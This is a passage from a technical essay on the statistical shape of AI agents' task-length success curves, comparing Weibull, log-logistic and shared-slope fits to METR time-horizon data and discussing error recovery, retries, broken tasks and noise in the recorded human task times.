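For tasks with the same B, this is a Weibull curve with κ = α, and Ord's model is the case α = 1. If all models share one α, a better model differs only in its smaller A, which stretches the curve. The ratio h50/h80 stays at 3.11^(1/α), so the trends in h50 and h80 run parallel on a log scale.

This leaves open why α should stay constant. It would if training lowered the surprisal of early and late steps in the same proportion. An improvement that mostly helped late steps, such as better memory, would lower α. A drop from 1 to 0.8 would raise the ratio of h50 to h80 from 3.1 to 4.1.

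Ududec also wanted a new model because METR's curves leave errors that are correlated in blocks. Some groups of AI models do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks are unexpectedly easy or hard for the same models. Ududec's fit removed the blocks among AI models but not those among tasks, and Ududec isn't sure why. One possible explanation is that agents are better at some types of work than others, which no function of task length can capture.

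In the LessWrong post *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) reinterprets Ord's formula. Sourbut treats the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its number of distinct requirements, modeled as N subtasks drawn at random from a large pool. If the agent cannot yet do a share P of the pool, its success rate is (1 − P)^N, and its horizon is roughly proportional to 1/P.

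To explain the trend, Sourbut guesses that P falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data. Developers have increased that data exponentially, and a power of an exponential is another exponential, so horizons grow exponentially too. If data growth slowed, the horizon would grow more slowly, but the curve would keep its shape. Sourbut acknowledges that the theory leaves out the gains from letting a model reason for longer on a task.

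Ord's agent, which fails by chance, and Sourbut's, which fails because it lacks a skill, produce the same curve when they attempt each task once. On a second attempt, Ord's agent may succeed, but Sourbut's will fail again at the same place.

In all these models, a pure stretch requires an improvement that lowers the risk of failure by the same proportion at early and late steps and on every kind of task. Many of the ways developers improve agents don't lower it so evenly.

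### Recovering from errors

In Ord's model an error is final. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple alternative in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, or fails permanently with probability b. If we count a task as a success when the run ends clean, then with r = 0 the success rate after N steps is (1 − q)^N, which is Ord's curve.

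The table uses their illustrative values, q = 3% and b = 5%, and raises r from zero to 25%. The horizons follow from the model's equations.

| | Success at 1 step | h90 | h80 | h50 | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 97% | 3.5 steps | 7 steps | 23 steps | 5% |
| 25% chance of recovery per step | 97% | 6.5 steps | 30 steps | 132 steps | 58% |

The long end of the curve moves out almost sixfold, while the short end hardly moves. In a very short task, every step is close to the last, so the agent has little or no time to correct an error. In a long task, most errors come early enough to correct, and the failure rate per step settles near q · b/(b + r), here 0.5% instead of 3%. Recovery therefore flattens the curve relative to its own h50. The ratio h50/h80 rises from 3.1 to 4.3, and a log-logistic fit would give a lower β.

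To detect this, researchers need runs labelled step by step so they can compare recovery rates between generations of models. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs and found that agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5% of cases. Recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Agents repairing software often missed their own errors, but failing tests and error messages helped them recover. Agents operating computers noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. Because r has so much room to rise, better recovery could still bend the curve a good deal, and it may have done so already. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

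The effect would be smaller if recovery gets harder in long runs. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents fixed 84% of failed checks within three further checks at one workload size, but only 70% when the workload was about sixteen times larger. The recovery rate fell for all five models.

### Retries with a checker

Suppose an agent makes n independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one if there is one. The agent fails only if every attempt fails:

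S′ = 1 − (1 − S)^n

With n = 3, a success rate of 50% becomes 88%. We find the new horizons by solving for the single-attempt success rate that yields each new rate. Three attempts reach 50% at the task length where one attempt succeeds 21% of the time, 80% where one succeeds 42%, and 99% where one succeeds 78%. The table applies this to agent A. Its last row assumes a weaker checker that lets through 10% of wrong answers.

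| Agent A | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | h50 | h80 | h99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1 h | 15 min | 36 s |
| Three attempts, perfect checker | 99% | 88% | 49% | 17% | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 25 min | 16 min |
| Three attempts, 10% of wrong answers pass | 97% | 83% | 45% | 15% | 3 h 21 min | 1 h 8 min | 5 min 46 s |

With a perfect checker, h50 grows about fourfold, h80 nearly sixfold and h99 by a factor of 27. Retries therefore lengthen the high-reliability horizons by the largest factor, which steepens the curve. They cube the failure rate on short tasks, tripling the slope there, but only triple the success rate on very long tasks. The weaker checker limits the gain at high reliability, where it was largest, because nearly all the remaining failures there are wrong answers that it accepted.

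Real retries help less than the formula suggests, because a task that defeats an agent once will often defeat it again. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct calculation, which is to compute 1 − (1 − p)^n for each task separately and then average the results. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest. If its chance on each of these mixed tasks were one half, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, whereas applying the formula to the 50% average would give 88%.

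In *CUA-SWE* (2026), one agent solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks (38%) at the first attempt, 17 (59%) within two attempts and 18 (62%) within three. If every task had been equally hard, the formula would have given 61% for two attempts and 76% for three. Further attempts add even less. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average failure rate over many problems falls only as a power law if enough of them have a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

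Checkers are also far from perfect. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to choose the best of an agent's runs, which raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. A perfect checker would have reached 97% with two runs, if the runs were independent.

Retries also take time. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs on the same total budget, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to optimise AI infrastructure. The single long run won nine of the 12 comparisons. Short runs were competitive on the smallest components but lost every comparison on whole systems. At a fixed budget, retries may raise the short end of the curve and lower the long end.

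An evaluator can measure the effect of retries by testing the same model with and without them. The effect is harder to measure when the agent tests and redoes its own work within what METR counts as one run. Recovery flattens the curve and retries steepen it, so an agent that improves at both could have the same slope, β, as its predecessor. The slope would then be stable only because the two effects cancel near the middle of the curve, and they might not cancel at 99%.

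### Broken tasks and runs cut short

If a share m of tasks is impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the scoring rejects correct answers, the measured curve is

S_measured(t) = (1 − m) · S(t)

and it can never rise above 1 − m. The damage is at the short end. With 5% of tasks broken, agent A's h50 falls from 60 minutes to 54, its h80 falls from 15 minutes to 11, and it has no 99% horizon at all.

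A ceiling like this is by itself consistent with the rescaling hypothesis. If the same share of tasks is broken at every length, agent B's measured horizons are 3 hours 36 minutes and 45 minutes, still four times agent A's. But METR's curve has to approach 100% on short tasks, so it can only fit failures there by becoming shallower. A stronger agent has more of its results near the ceiling, so its fitted β will fall further, and the analyst would see a change of shape caused by the test.

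A ceiling does bend the true curve if it differs between agents, for instance because a new model refuses some cybersecurity tasks that the old one attempted. It also bends the curve if broken tasks cluster at certain lengths, because those tasks stay at the same lengths while the rest of the curve moves right. The sign to look for is a group of tasks that several strong agents all fail every time, even though the tasks are well within their horizons. People can then inspect those tasks and refit the curve with the ceiling as an extra parameter to see how much of the slope it accounts for.

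Limits on steps, tokens or running time affect the long-task end of the curve. Suppose a token limit stops every run on tasks longer than eight hours. Agent B, with an h50 of four hours, keeps its usual horizons, and only its success rate on 16-hour tasks changes, dropping from 20% to zero. A successor with a true h50 of 16 hours and an h80 of four would have a measured h50 of only eight hours but a correct h80, so its curve would look much steeper than B's. If developers raised the limit in proportion to the horizon, the cut-off would shift with the rest of the curve, and the improvement would still appear as a stretch.

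The test is to run the same agent again with a larger budget. In *AIChipBench* (2026), where agents design AI chips, the number of accepted designs fell from 252 of 288 to 115 of 288 as the number of steps the chip had to carry out rose from one to 16. A 50% larger budget raised the 16-step figure to 169, so the limited budget caused a good part of the drop. *DeskCraft* (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 up to 300 actions on desktop tasks. Its success rate was 17% within 25 actions, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181, and further actions added almost nothing. A limit of 25 actions would therefore have halved the score.

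Context, the text that a model can take into account at once, is a softer limit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task appeared within a longer history, although the agents could still access the necessary information. Recording which runs hit a hard limit would miss this loss, so researchers have to vary the length of the history while keeping the task the same.

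### Skills that become more even

Frailty is the statisticians' name for hidden differences in risk, here among tasks of the same length. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard, as in Ord's model, but that the hazard Z varies from task to task. The success curve is then an average of exponentials:

S(t) = average of exp(−Z · t)

If Z is exponentially distributed with a mean of one per hour, the average is 1/(1 + t), with t in hours. This is agent A's curve and also Hilton's model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise from mixing constant hazards in this way. Ord's account of a single task and Hilton's curve for a whole test suite can therefore both be right.

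Dividing every task's hazard by c turns S(t) into S(t/c), which stretches the curve without changing its shape, however much the hazards differ between tasks. Making the hazards more equal would bend the curve. If all tasks became equally hard for agent A while its h50 stayed at one hour, its curve would become Ord's. Its h80 would rise from 15 minutes to 19 and its h99 from 36 seconds to 52, but its success rate on four-hour tasks would fall from 20% to 6%.

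In practice, a developer would even out an agent's skills by improving the weak ones. This would mostly raise the success rate on short tasks, because weak skills cause a large share of the failures there, while the few successes on very long tasks come from work that already suits the agent. Selective training can instead raise the success rate on longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because these make up most of the samples between two and four hours. That would raise the curve in that range and leave the rest unchanged.

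Repeated runs can show whether skills are becoming more even. Suppose an agent completes half the tasks of some length. If the tasks are all equally hard for it, two runs on the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes the same half and never the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. GPT-5's pattern near its horizon implies about 42%, again taking its chance on the mixed tasks as one half. A lower figure for a later agent, measured at that agent's own horizon, would mean more even skills. The runs have to be independent, because Zhao warns that runs launched together can share an infrastructure fault, which makes them agree more often and an agent's skills look less even than they are.

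## What shapes have been fitted to successive models?

Better recovery would flatten newer agents' curves, and more retries would steepen them. If either effect has dominated, the fitted curves of successive models should show it. In a January blog post, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted survival curves to METR's results one model at a time to see whether more capable AI models are better at correcting errors on long tasks. Hamilton took the question from cancer biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways to correct errors.

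### Free fits with a steady shape

Hamilton fitted each model's results twice, once with a Weibull curve and once with METR's log-logistic curve. Both have one parameter for scale and one for shape, and both parameters could differ from model to model. In the Weibull fits the scale appears as λ, a rate of failure, so a better agent has a lower λ:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

The shape κ was below 1 for every model, which means that the fitted hazard always fell as tasks got longer. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. From the oldest models to the newest, λ fell by orders of magnitude, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability. (Hamilton writes of model size, but the chart compares κ with each model's accuracy.)

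If κ is the same for every agent, halving λ doubles every horizon. Hamilton's result is the most direct published support for the rescaling hypothesis because the fits allowed a different shape for each generation, yet they showed a large change in scale and no visible trend in shape.

Finding no trend in κ does not show that all models share one value. Hamilton warns that the estimates of κ and λ are correlated, the data are limited and the risk of overfitting is high. Weak models fail almost everything beyond the shortest tasks, so their results give imprecise estimates of κ, and Hamilton considers GPT-2's value uninterpretable. Even a common κ could not show whether progress rescales time to failure or follows a proportional hazards model, because a stretched Weibull fits both descriptions.

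Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a curve by how likely it makes the data, with a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalties are equal and the BIC favours whichever curve makes the results more likely. It favoured the Weibull for seven language models and the log-logistic for the other seven.

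Hamilton also fitted a hierarchical model, which treats the agents' parameters as draws from a common distribution and pulls noisy estimates towards the average. The results slightly favoured the log-logistic. This method reduces the risk of reading too much into one agent's results, but it also makes the agents look more alike, so it adds little evidence that they share a shape.

The Weibull and log-logistic families fit about equally well, which leaves some doubt about whether the steady κ reflects a constant shape. If the true curves are log-logistic with the same slope β for every agent, Weibull fits should give weak agents a lower κ than strong ones. A κ with no trend could therefore mean that β falls slightly as agents get stronger.

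### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to give up his null hypothesis of a constant hazard. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 4, 2026) that agents probably have no fixed half-life.

Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. If κ were really 1, some of the estimates should have landed above it. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the exponential curve is a Weibull with κ fixed at 1, so freeing κ can only improve the fit.

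Two things weaken this argument a little. The models attempted the same tasks, so their estimates are not independent, and errors in the recorded human times flatten every agent's curve and lower every κ. But the errors are probably too small to explain the result. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaged over the suite, with errors of that size, a true κ of 1 would be estimated as roughly 0.9, which is well above most of the fitted values.

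Compared with a constant hazard, κ = 0.6 means more success on tasks longer than the agent's h50 and less on shorter ones. The agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its h50, rather than 6%, and 74% of tasks a quarter as long, rather than 84%. Ord describes this as a hazard that declines during the task, although a fit across many tasks cannot show how risk changes within one run.

Ord and Hamilton describe the same estimates of κ differently. Ord says they cluster around 0.6, while Hamilton gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. h50 is 6.6 times h80 when κ is 0.6, and 3.5 times when κ is 0.9. Kwa and colleagues found that h50 was four to six times h80, which corresponds to a κ between 0.63 and 0.82 and agrees better with Hamilton's range.

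### Published horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's published horizons allow a rough check on individual models. The last two columns of the table give the β and the κ that would produce each ratio of h50 to h80.

| Model | Released | h50 in minutes (95% interval) | h80 in minutes | h50/h80 | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 1 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
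| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 (28–94) | 15 | 3.9 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 (48–165) | 20 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 20 | 4.3 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 (48–235) | 15 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 (68–281) | 25 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | 32 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
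| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 27 | 10.6 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 (318–3,960) | 70 | 10.3 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

All but the last row use the 1.0 suite. The intervals come from the list that METR published in January 2026, where a few of the 50% horizons differ by up to three minutes from those first announced. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected the 80% horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Cotra reported the interval for Opus 4.6, and its 80% horizon is worked back from an adjusted figure in METR's March note. The rows before 2026 contain the fitting error that METR corrected in March, which lowered the 80% horizons of all models somewhat.

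From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h50 grew 32-fold while the ratio barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.4. For the models in between, the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 7.1 with no steady trend. A pure rescaling with noisy measurements would produce roughly this pattern.

The two newest models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have almost the same h80, but the h50 of Opus 4.5 is more than twice as long, so no single stretch factor turns one fitted curve into the other. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both horizons grew by a factor of about 2.5. This suggests one change of shape followed by a stretch, much like the mutant worms whose survival curves had a new shape but still rescaled with temperature. The evidence for the stretch is weak, however, because the two Opus models' horizons come from different versions of the suite, and the move from version 1.0 to 1.1 alone raised GPT-5's h50 by 55%.

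By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks. These horizons measure how far the curve of success rate against task length has shifted, but not whether its shape has changed.

### Why the 80% trend is not a second witness

METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the slope of that curve fixes the gap between them:

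ln h80 = ln h50 − (ln 4)/β

The gap between ln h50 and ln h80 depends only on the slope β, so the two horizons double at the same rate if and only if β has no trend. The parallel trends and the stable slope are therefore the same evidence, and citing both would count it twice.

Judging by the doubling times, the fitted slope drifted little in the early data. h50 doubled about eleven times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimate doubling times of 207 days for h50 and 204 days for h80, so over that period h80 gained about a sixth of a doubling on h50, and the ratio of h50 to h80 shrank by about a tenth. These figures describe only the middle of the fitted curve. METR would prefer a flexible curve that could fit the top and bottom separately, but says the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters.

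### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Ord had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR added Opus 4.5, and was quite sure the new model's κ would be closer to the human value of about 0.37. Its 50% horizon was far ahead of other models' but its 80% horizon was ordinary, which is what a flatter curve would produce. In METR's fit, the 50% horizon is 10.6 times the 80% horizon. That ratio corresponds to a κ of 0.48, about halfway between 0.6 and the human value.

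Hamilton reran the analysis on February 3 with Claude Opus 4.5 included and didn't find the flatter shape. According to Ord, Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other agents' and a λ similar to people's. This puzzled Ord, because a change in κ would have explained the two horizons perfectly. He suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

Using a Weibull instead of a log-logistic curve is unlikely to be the reason. METR fitted both curves to Opus 4.6 and got nearly the same ratio, about 10. That ratio implies a κ of about 0.5, which is below Hamilton's range for leading models.

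A change in the data is a more plausible explanation. The ratio of 10.6 comes from the 1.0 suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Hamilton's rerun used newly released data, probably from the 1.1 suite, which METR had published five days earlier and which had 31 such tasks. On the new suite, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. The older data barely constrained the Opus 4.5 curve for long tasks, so a few results could have changed its slope a great deal.

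METR's work on Opus 4.6 shows how this can happen. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve shallower, as broken tasks do. Each one strongly affects the fit, because a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at the 50% horizon. The shallower curve lowers h80 and, because no task takes longer than 30 hours, raises h50 to lengths where few results can constrain it.

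To measure the effect, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This could only raise the agent's success rate, but its h50 fell from 12 hours to nine. Its h80 almost doubled, to just over two hours. The ratio of h50 to h80 therefore dropped from about 10 to a little over 4, so a small number of failures on easy tasks had caused most of the apparent change of shape.

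Those failures may be real. An agent that occasionally fails a five-minute task for no obvious reason has a reliability problem, and its true 99% horizon may be very short. But a minimum rate of random errors that remains even on easy tasks differs from a curve that has become flatter at every task length, and a two-parameter fit cannot distinguish the two.

A few long tasks also had a large influence. On the four RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.5 did not always solve, its success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%. Removing the publicly available tasks, which include every RE-Bench problem, cut the h50 of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems, which make up a good part of the suite's longer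 tasks.

Errors in the recorded human times may explain more of the shallow slope. METR tried to remove their effect by adding more error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This adjustment lowered the ratio for Opus 4.6 to 6.0 on the log-logistic curve and 5.5 on the Weibull. The Weibull ratio corresponds to a κ of 0.66, which is again within the range of the other models. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% in the h50 of frontier models.

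The high ratios for the two Opus models are therefore weak evidence of a new shape. They also give reason for caution about the steadiness of the earlier ratios, because if a few easy failures can move the ratio from 4 to 10, the measurement could equally well miss a real change.

### How large a change could stay hidden?

METR publishes intervals for h50 but seldom for the slope. The two uncertainties are linked, however, and the link gives a rough answer. Suppose that an evaluator has ρ independent tasks per unit of ln t, spread evenly on both sides of an agent's horizon. For METR's curve, standard likelihood theory gives these standard errors (SE):

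SE(ln h50) = 1/√(ρβ)

SE(β)/β = √(3β/(π²ρ))

Dividing the error in the slope by the error in the horizon removes ρ, the number that nobody knows:

SE(β)/β = (√3/π) · β · SE(ln h50) ≈ 0.55 · β · SE(ln h50)

METR's note on the method's limits puts the usual error bars on h50 at about a factor of two in each direction, so SE(ln h50) is about 0.35. With the average slope, β = 0.87, the relative standard error in the slope is then 17%, and its 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.16. An agent whose true slope is exactly average could therefore show a ratio of h50 to h80 anywhere from 3.3 to 10.9.

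Every ratio in the table falls within that range, including those of both Opus models, so all nine agents could share a single shape. By the same calculation, though, one agent's slope could differ from the average by a third without the difference being detectable. Differences between two agents are even harder to detect. If their errors were independent, their slopes would have to differ by nearly half. Testing both on the same tasks helps if their horizons are close, because they then share much of the error. It helps less if their horizons are far apart, because different tasks then determine each slope. The calculation also understates the uncertainty for the newest agents, whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

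Averaging over many models narrows the uncertainty. Hamilton's comparison has 14 models, so an analyst could compare the average slope of the weaker seven with that of the stronger seven. If the errors were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 18%. In practice it would be wider, because the estimates for the strong models all depend on the same few long tasks, so a 20% drift in β could go undetected. If κ is about as uncertain as β, noise around one common value would produce a range at least as wide as Hamilton's 0.6 to 0.9.

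A drift of that size would have little effect on the headline trend. If β fell from 0.87 to 0.70 while h50 grew 32-fold, the ratio of h50 to h80 would rise from 4.9 to 7.2. h80 would then grow 22-fold, and its doubling time would be about 13% longer than that of h50. METR's intervals are wide enough that the two trends could look parallel. But the same drift would raise the ratio of h50 to h99 from about 200 to about 700. The published fits rule out a dramatic change of shape across generations, such as a doubling of β, but not smaller changes that would matter to anyone who needs very reliable agents.

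### The human curve

Hamilton fitted the same Weibull curve to people's attempts at METR's tasks and found a κ of about 0.37, far lower than any leading model's. After the February rerun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had a λ similar to people's, but people's κ was still lower.

Two Weibull curves with the same λ but different κ cross at t = 1/λ, where both success rates are 37%. The curve with the larger κ is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones. At a tenth of the crossing length, an agent with κ = 0.6 completes 78% of tasks and people complete 65%. At four times the crossing length, the agent completes 10% and people complete 19%. Hamilton reads the low human κ as a sign that people correct their errors better. Once a person understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes, they rarely fail later.

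The human curve at short task lengths makes that reading doubtful. With κ = 0.37, h50 is 21 times h80. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their 80% horizon would be about four minutes. METR's recruits are skilled professionals, and it's hard to believe that they fail a fifth of four-minute tasks because the work is too difficult.

METR says that its recruits often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Such failures flatten a curve because they lower the success rate even on easy tasks. Suppose the true human κ were 0.6, like that of many agents, and one attempt in eight failed for a reason unrelated to the task's length. The measured human success rate would then be seven-eighths of the true rate at every length. The human h50 would fall by about 30% and the h80 by about 78%, and their ratio would correspond to a κ of 0.37. A modest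 rate of abandoned or spoiled attempts could therefore produce the whole gap in κ between people and agents.

Pay limits mostly affect long tasks. A contractor who sees that a task will run for days may stop once the remaining effort isn't worth the money. That turns possible successes into failures and makes the human curve look steeper than it should, which raises κ. Giving up early on tasks of every length has the opposite effect, and success rates alone aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

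Taking the recorded task lengths from the same people adds another distortion. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that only a few fast workers complete gets a short recorded time. It is then grouped with easier tasks and lowers the human success rate at that length, which flattens the curve. If METR's stronger recruits attempted the harder tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspects they may have, the measured human success rate on long tasks would also be higher than any one person would achieve.

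The human curve also pools people with different skills, whereas each agent's curve comes from a single model. Mixing strong and weak workers produces a flatter curve than the individual workers' curves, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

Hamilton suggests that training agents to lower their hazard over time, as people seem to, may do more to make them dependable than reducing λ further. But as Ord points out, at a fixed 50% horizon a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, so lowering κ is not an improvement in itself. If spoiled attempts produced part of the human κ, an agent could match it by failing more often at easy work.

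## Does one shared shape predict results better than a separate shape for each model?

An analyst who distrusts separately fitted slopes can make all agents share one slope and see whether predictions get better or worse. Analysts usually check this with cross-validation, fitting the curves to some of the results and scoring the predictions against the rest. If successive agents have differently shaped curves, sharing a slope should make the predictions worse.

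Alexander Barry ran this comparison for METR in the March 2026 note that also contains the refits of Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison covers 20 models, from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### From a fitting error to a shared slope

METR had just corrected a mistake in its code. The code was supposed to find the horizon and slope that made each agent's results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. This made every fitted curve a little too shallow.

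A curve that is too shallow pivots around the task lengths where most of the agent's results lie. A strong agent has most of its results on tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. The shallow curve then falls to 50% at too long a task length, so it overstates the horizon, while for a weak agent it understates it. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

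The penalty could also create false differences in shape, because it has the most influence where the data constrain the slope least, as with agents near the end of the task suite.

Barry saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, but thought it could make sense to pull them towards their average. Predictions for unseen tasks improved as he pulled harder. At the limit, all agents share a single slope, and Barry included this version among eleven alternatives to METR's curve.

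Several of the others allow for failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a one-in-200 chance of failure. Another replaces the logistic curve with one based on the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 100% much more slowly. Barry also tried the Weibull distribution, fits that minimise squared error, and four methods that assume no formula, including a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the agent most sensitive to the choice of method, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two.

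Barry held out one agent's attempts at one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the model to the remaining data, and predicted the held-out attempts. He scored the predictions by squared error and by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The shared slope did best on both measures. Barry concluded that the noise added by estimating a slope for each agent outweighs the benefit.

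The procedure may have slightly favoured the shared slope, because it left out only one agent's attempts at the family, and the other agents' attempts at the same tasks still helped set that slope.

### What noise in human times does to the slope

The shared slope changes Opus 4.6's horizons a good deal. The table compares four of Barry's fits before and after he adjusted for errors in the recorded human times. The unadjusted figures for the last three rows are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

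| Curve for Opus 4.6 | h50 | h80 | h50/h80 | Adjusted h50 | Adjusted h80 | Adjusted h50/h80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 8.8 | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 9.9 | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

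Before the adjustment, the 50% horizon from the shared slope is more than three and a half hours shorter than the one from METR's own fit. Afterward, the two horizons differ by 13 minutes. The ratio of h50 to h80 under the shared slope is 5.2 both before and after the adjustment, which corresponds to a β of about 0.84. The other ratios all fall to between 5 and 6 after the adjustment.

Errors in human times may flatten the newest agents' curves most, because the errors are larger on long tasks. Barry models them as log-normal, with a standard deviation in natural-log units of 1.05 when METR relies on an estimate and 0.78/√n when n people completed the task (0.45 for three people). Most tasks of eight hours or more, where the strongest agents' curves fall, have only an estimate, so their errors are about twice as large. The size of the effect is very uncertain. When Barry added further noise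 of about the same size, Opus 4.6's h50 sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

### A shared slope is a pure stretch

If all agents share one β, METR's curves differ only in h50, so each is a stretched copy of the others. The standard AFT notation, which *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses in a survival analysis of language models under adversarial attack, makes this explicit:

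log T = μ_j + σ · ε

Here T is the time to failure, μ_j is the natural log of agent j's h50, σ is 1/β, and ε follows the standard logistic distribution. Switching to a better agent adds a constant to log T, which multiplies T by a constant. Separate slopes also allow the shape to change, because they let σ differ between agents, so that failure times are more spread out for some agents than for others even on a log scale.

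The curve that predicted best in Barry's comparison is therefore an exact AFT model. Because it is log-logistic, it is also an exact PO model, and we could distinguish the two only if the curve bent.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found such a bend in October 2026. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and first repeated Barry's comparison under stricter conditions. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so the fit excluded every agent's attempts at the tasks being predicted.

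They scored the predictions in four ways. Two were Barry's measures, squared error and log loss. The other two tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They also weighted the tasks in three ways: every task equally, every task family equally, and METR's compromise between the two. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the 50% horizon score with all tasks weighted equally.

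Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve f, still shared by all agents, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. An agent's log-odds of success are its ability, a_j, minus a constant multiple of that difficulty. Their first model fits this relation directly. Their second also gives each task and family its own random difficulty. Both models had better point estimates than the shared straight line on all 12 measures. Barry had tried flexible monotone curves without success, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest this was probably because each agent had its own curve.

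The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, knowing how long a task is barely helps predict whether an agent will complete it. The method does not allow f to fall, so it would also produce a nearly flat stretch if longer tasks there were slightly easier.

Most of the improvement comes from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose curves cross 50% inside the flat stretch. These agents are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual agents, the second model's gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest agents, the straight line and both flexible models nearly coincide. The evidence for the bend therefore comes from pooling agents, and it applies mostly to agents that are now old.

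### Shifting difficulty is not the same as stretching time

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not discuss accelerated failure time, so any conclusion about rescaling is an inference from the form of their model.

Agents in their first model differ only in a_j, which makes it a PO model, and the flat stretch in f means that it can't also be an AFT model. (In their second model, PO holds for tasks of a given difficulty, and only approximately for the average over all tasks of a given length.)

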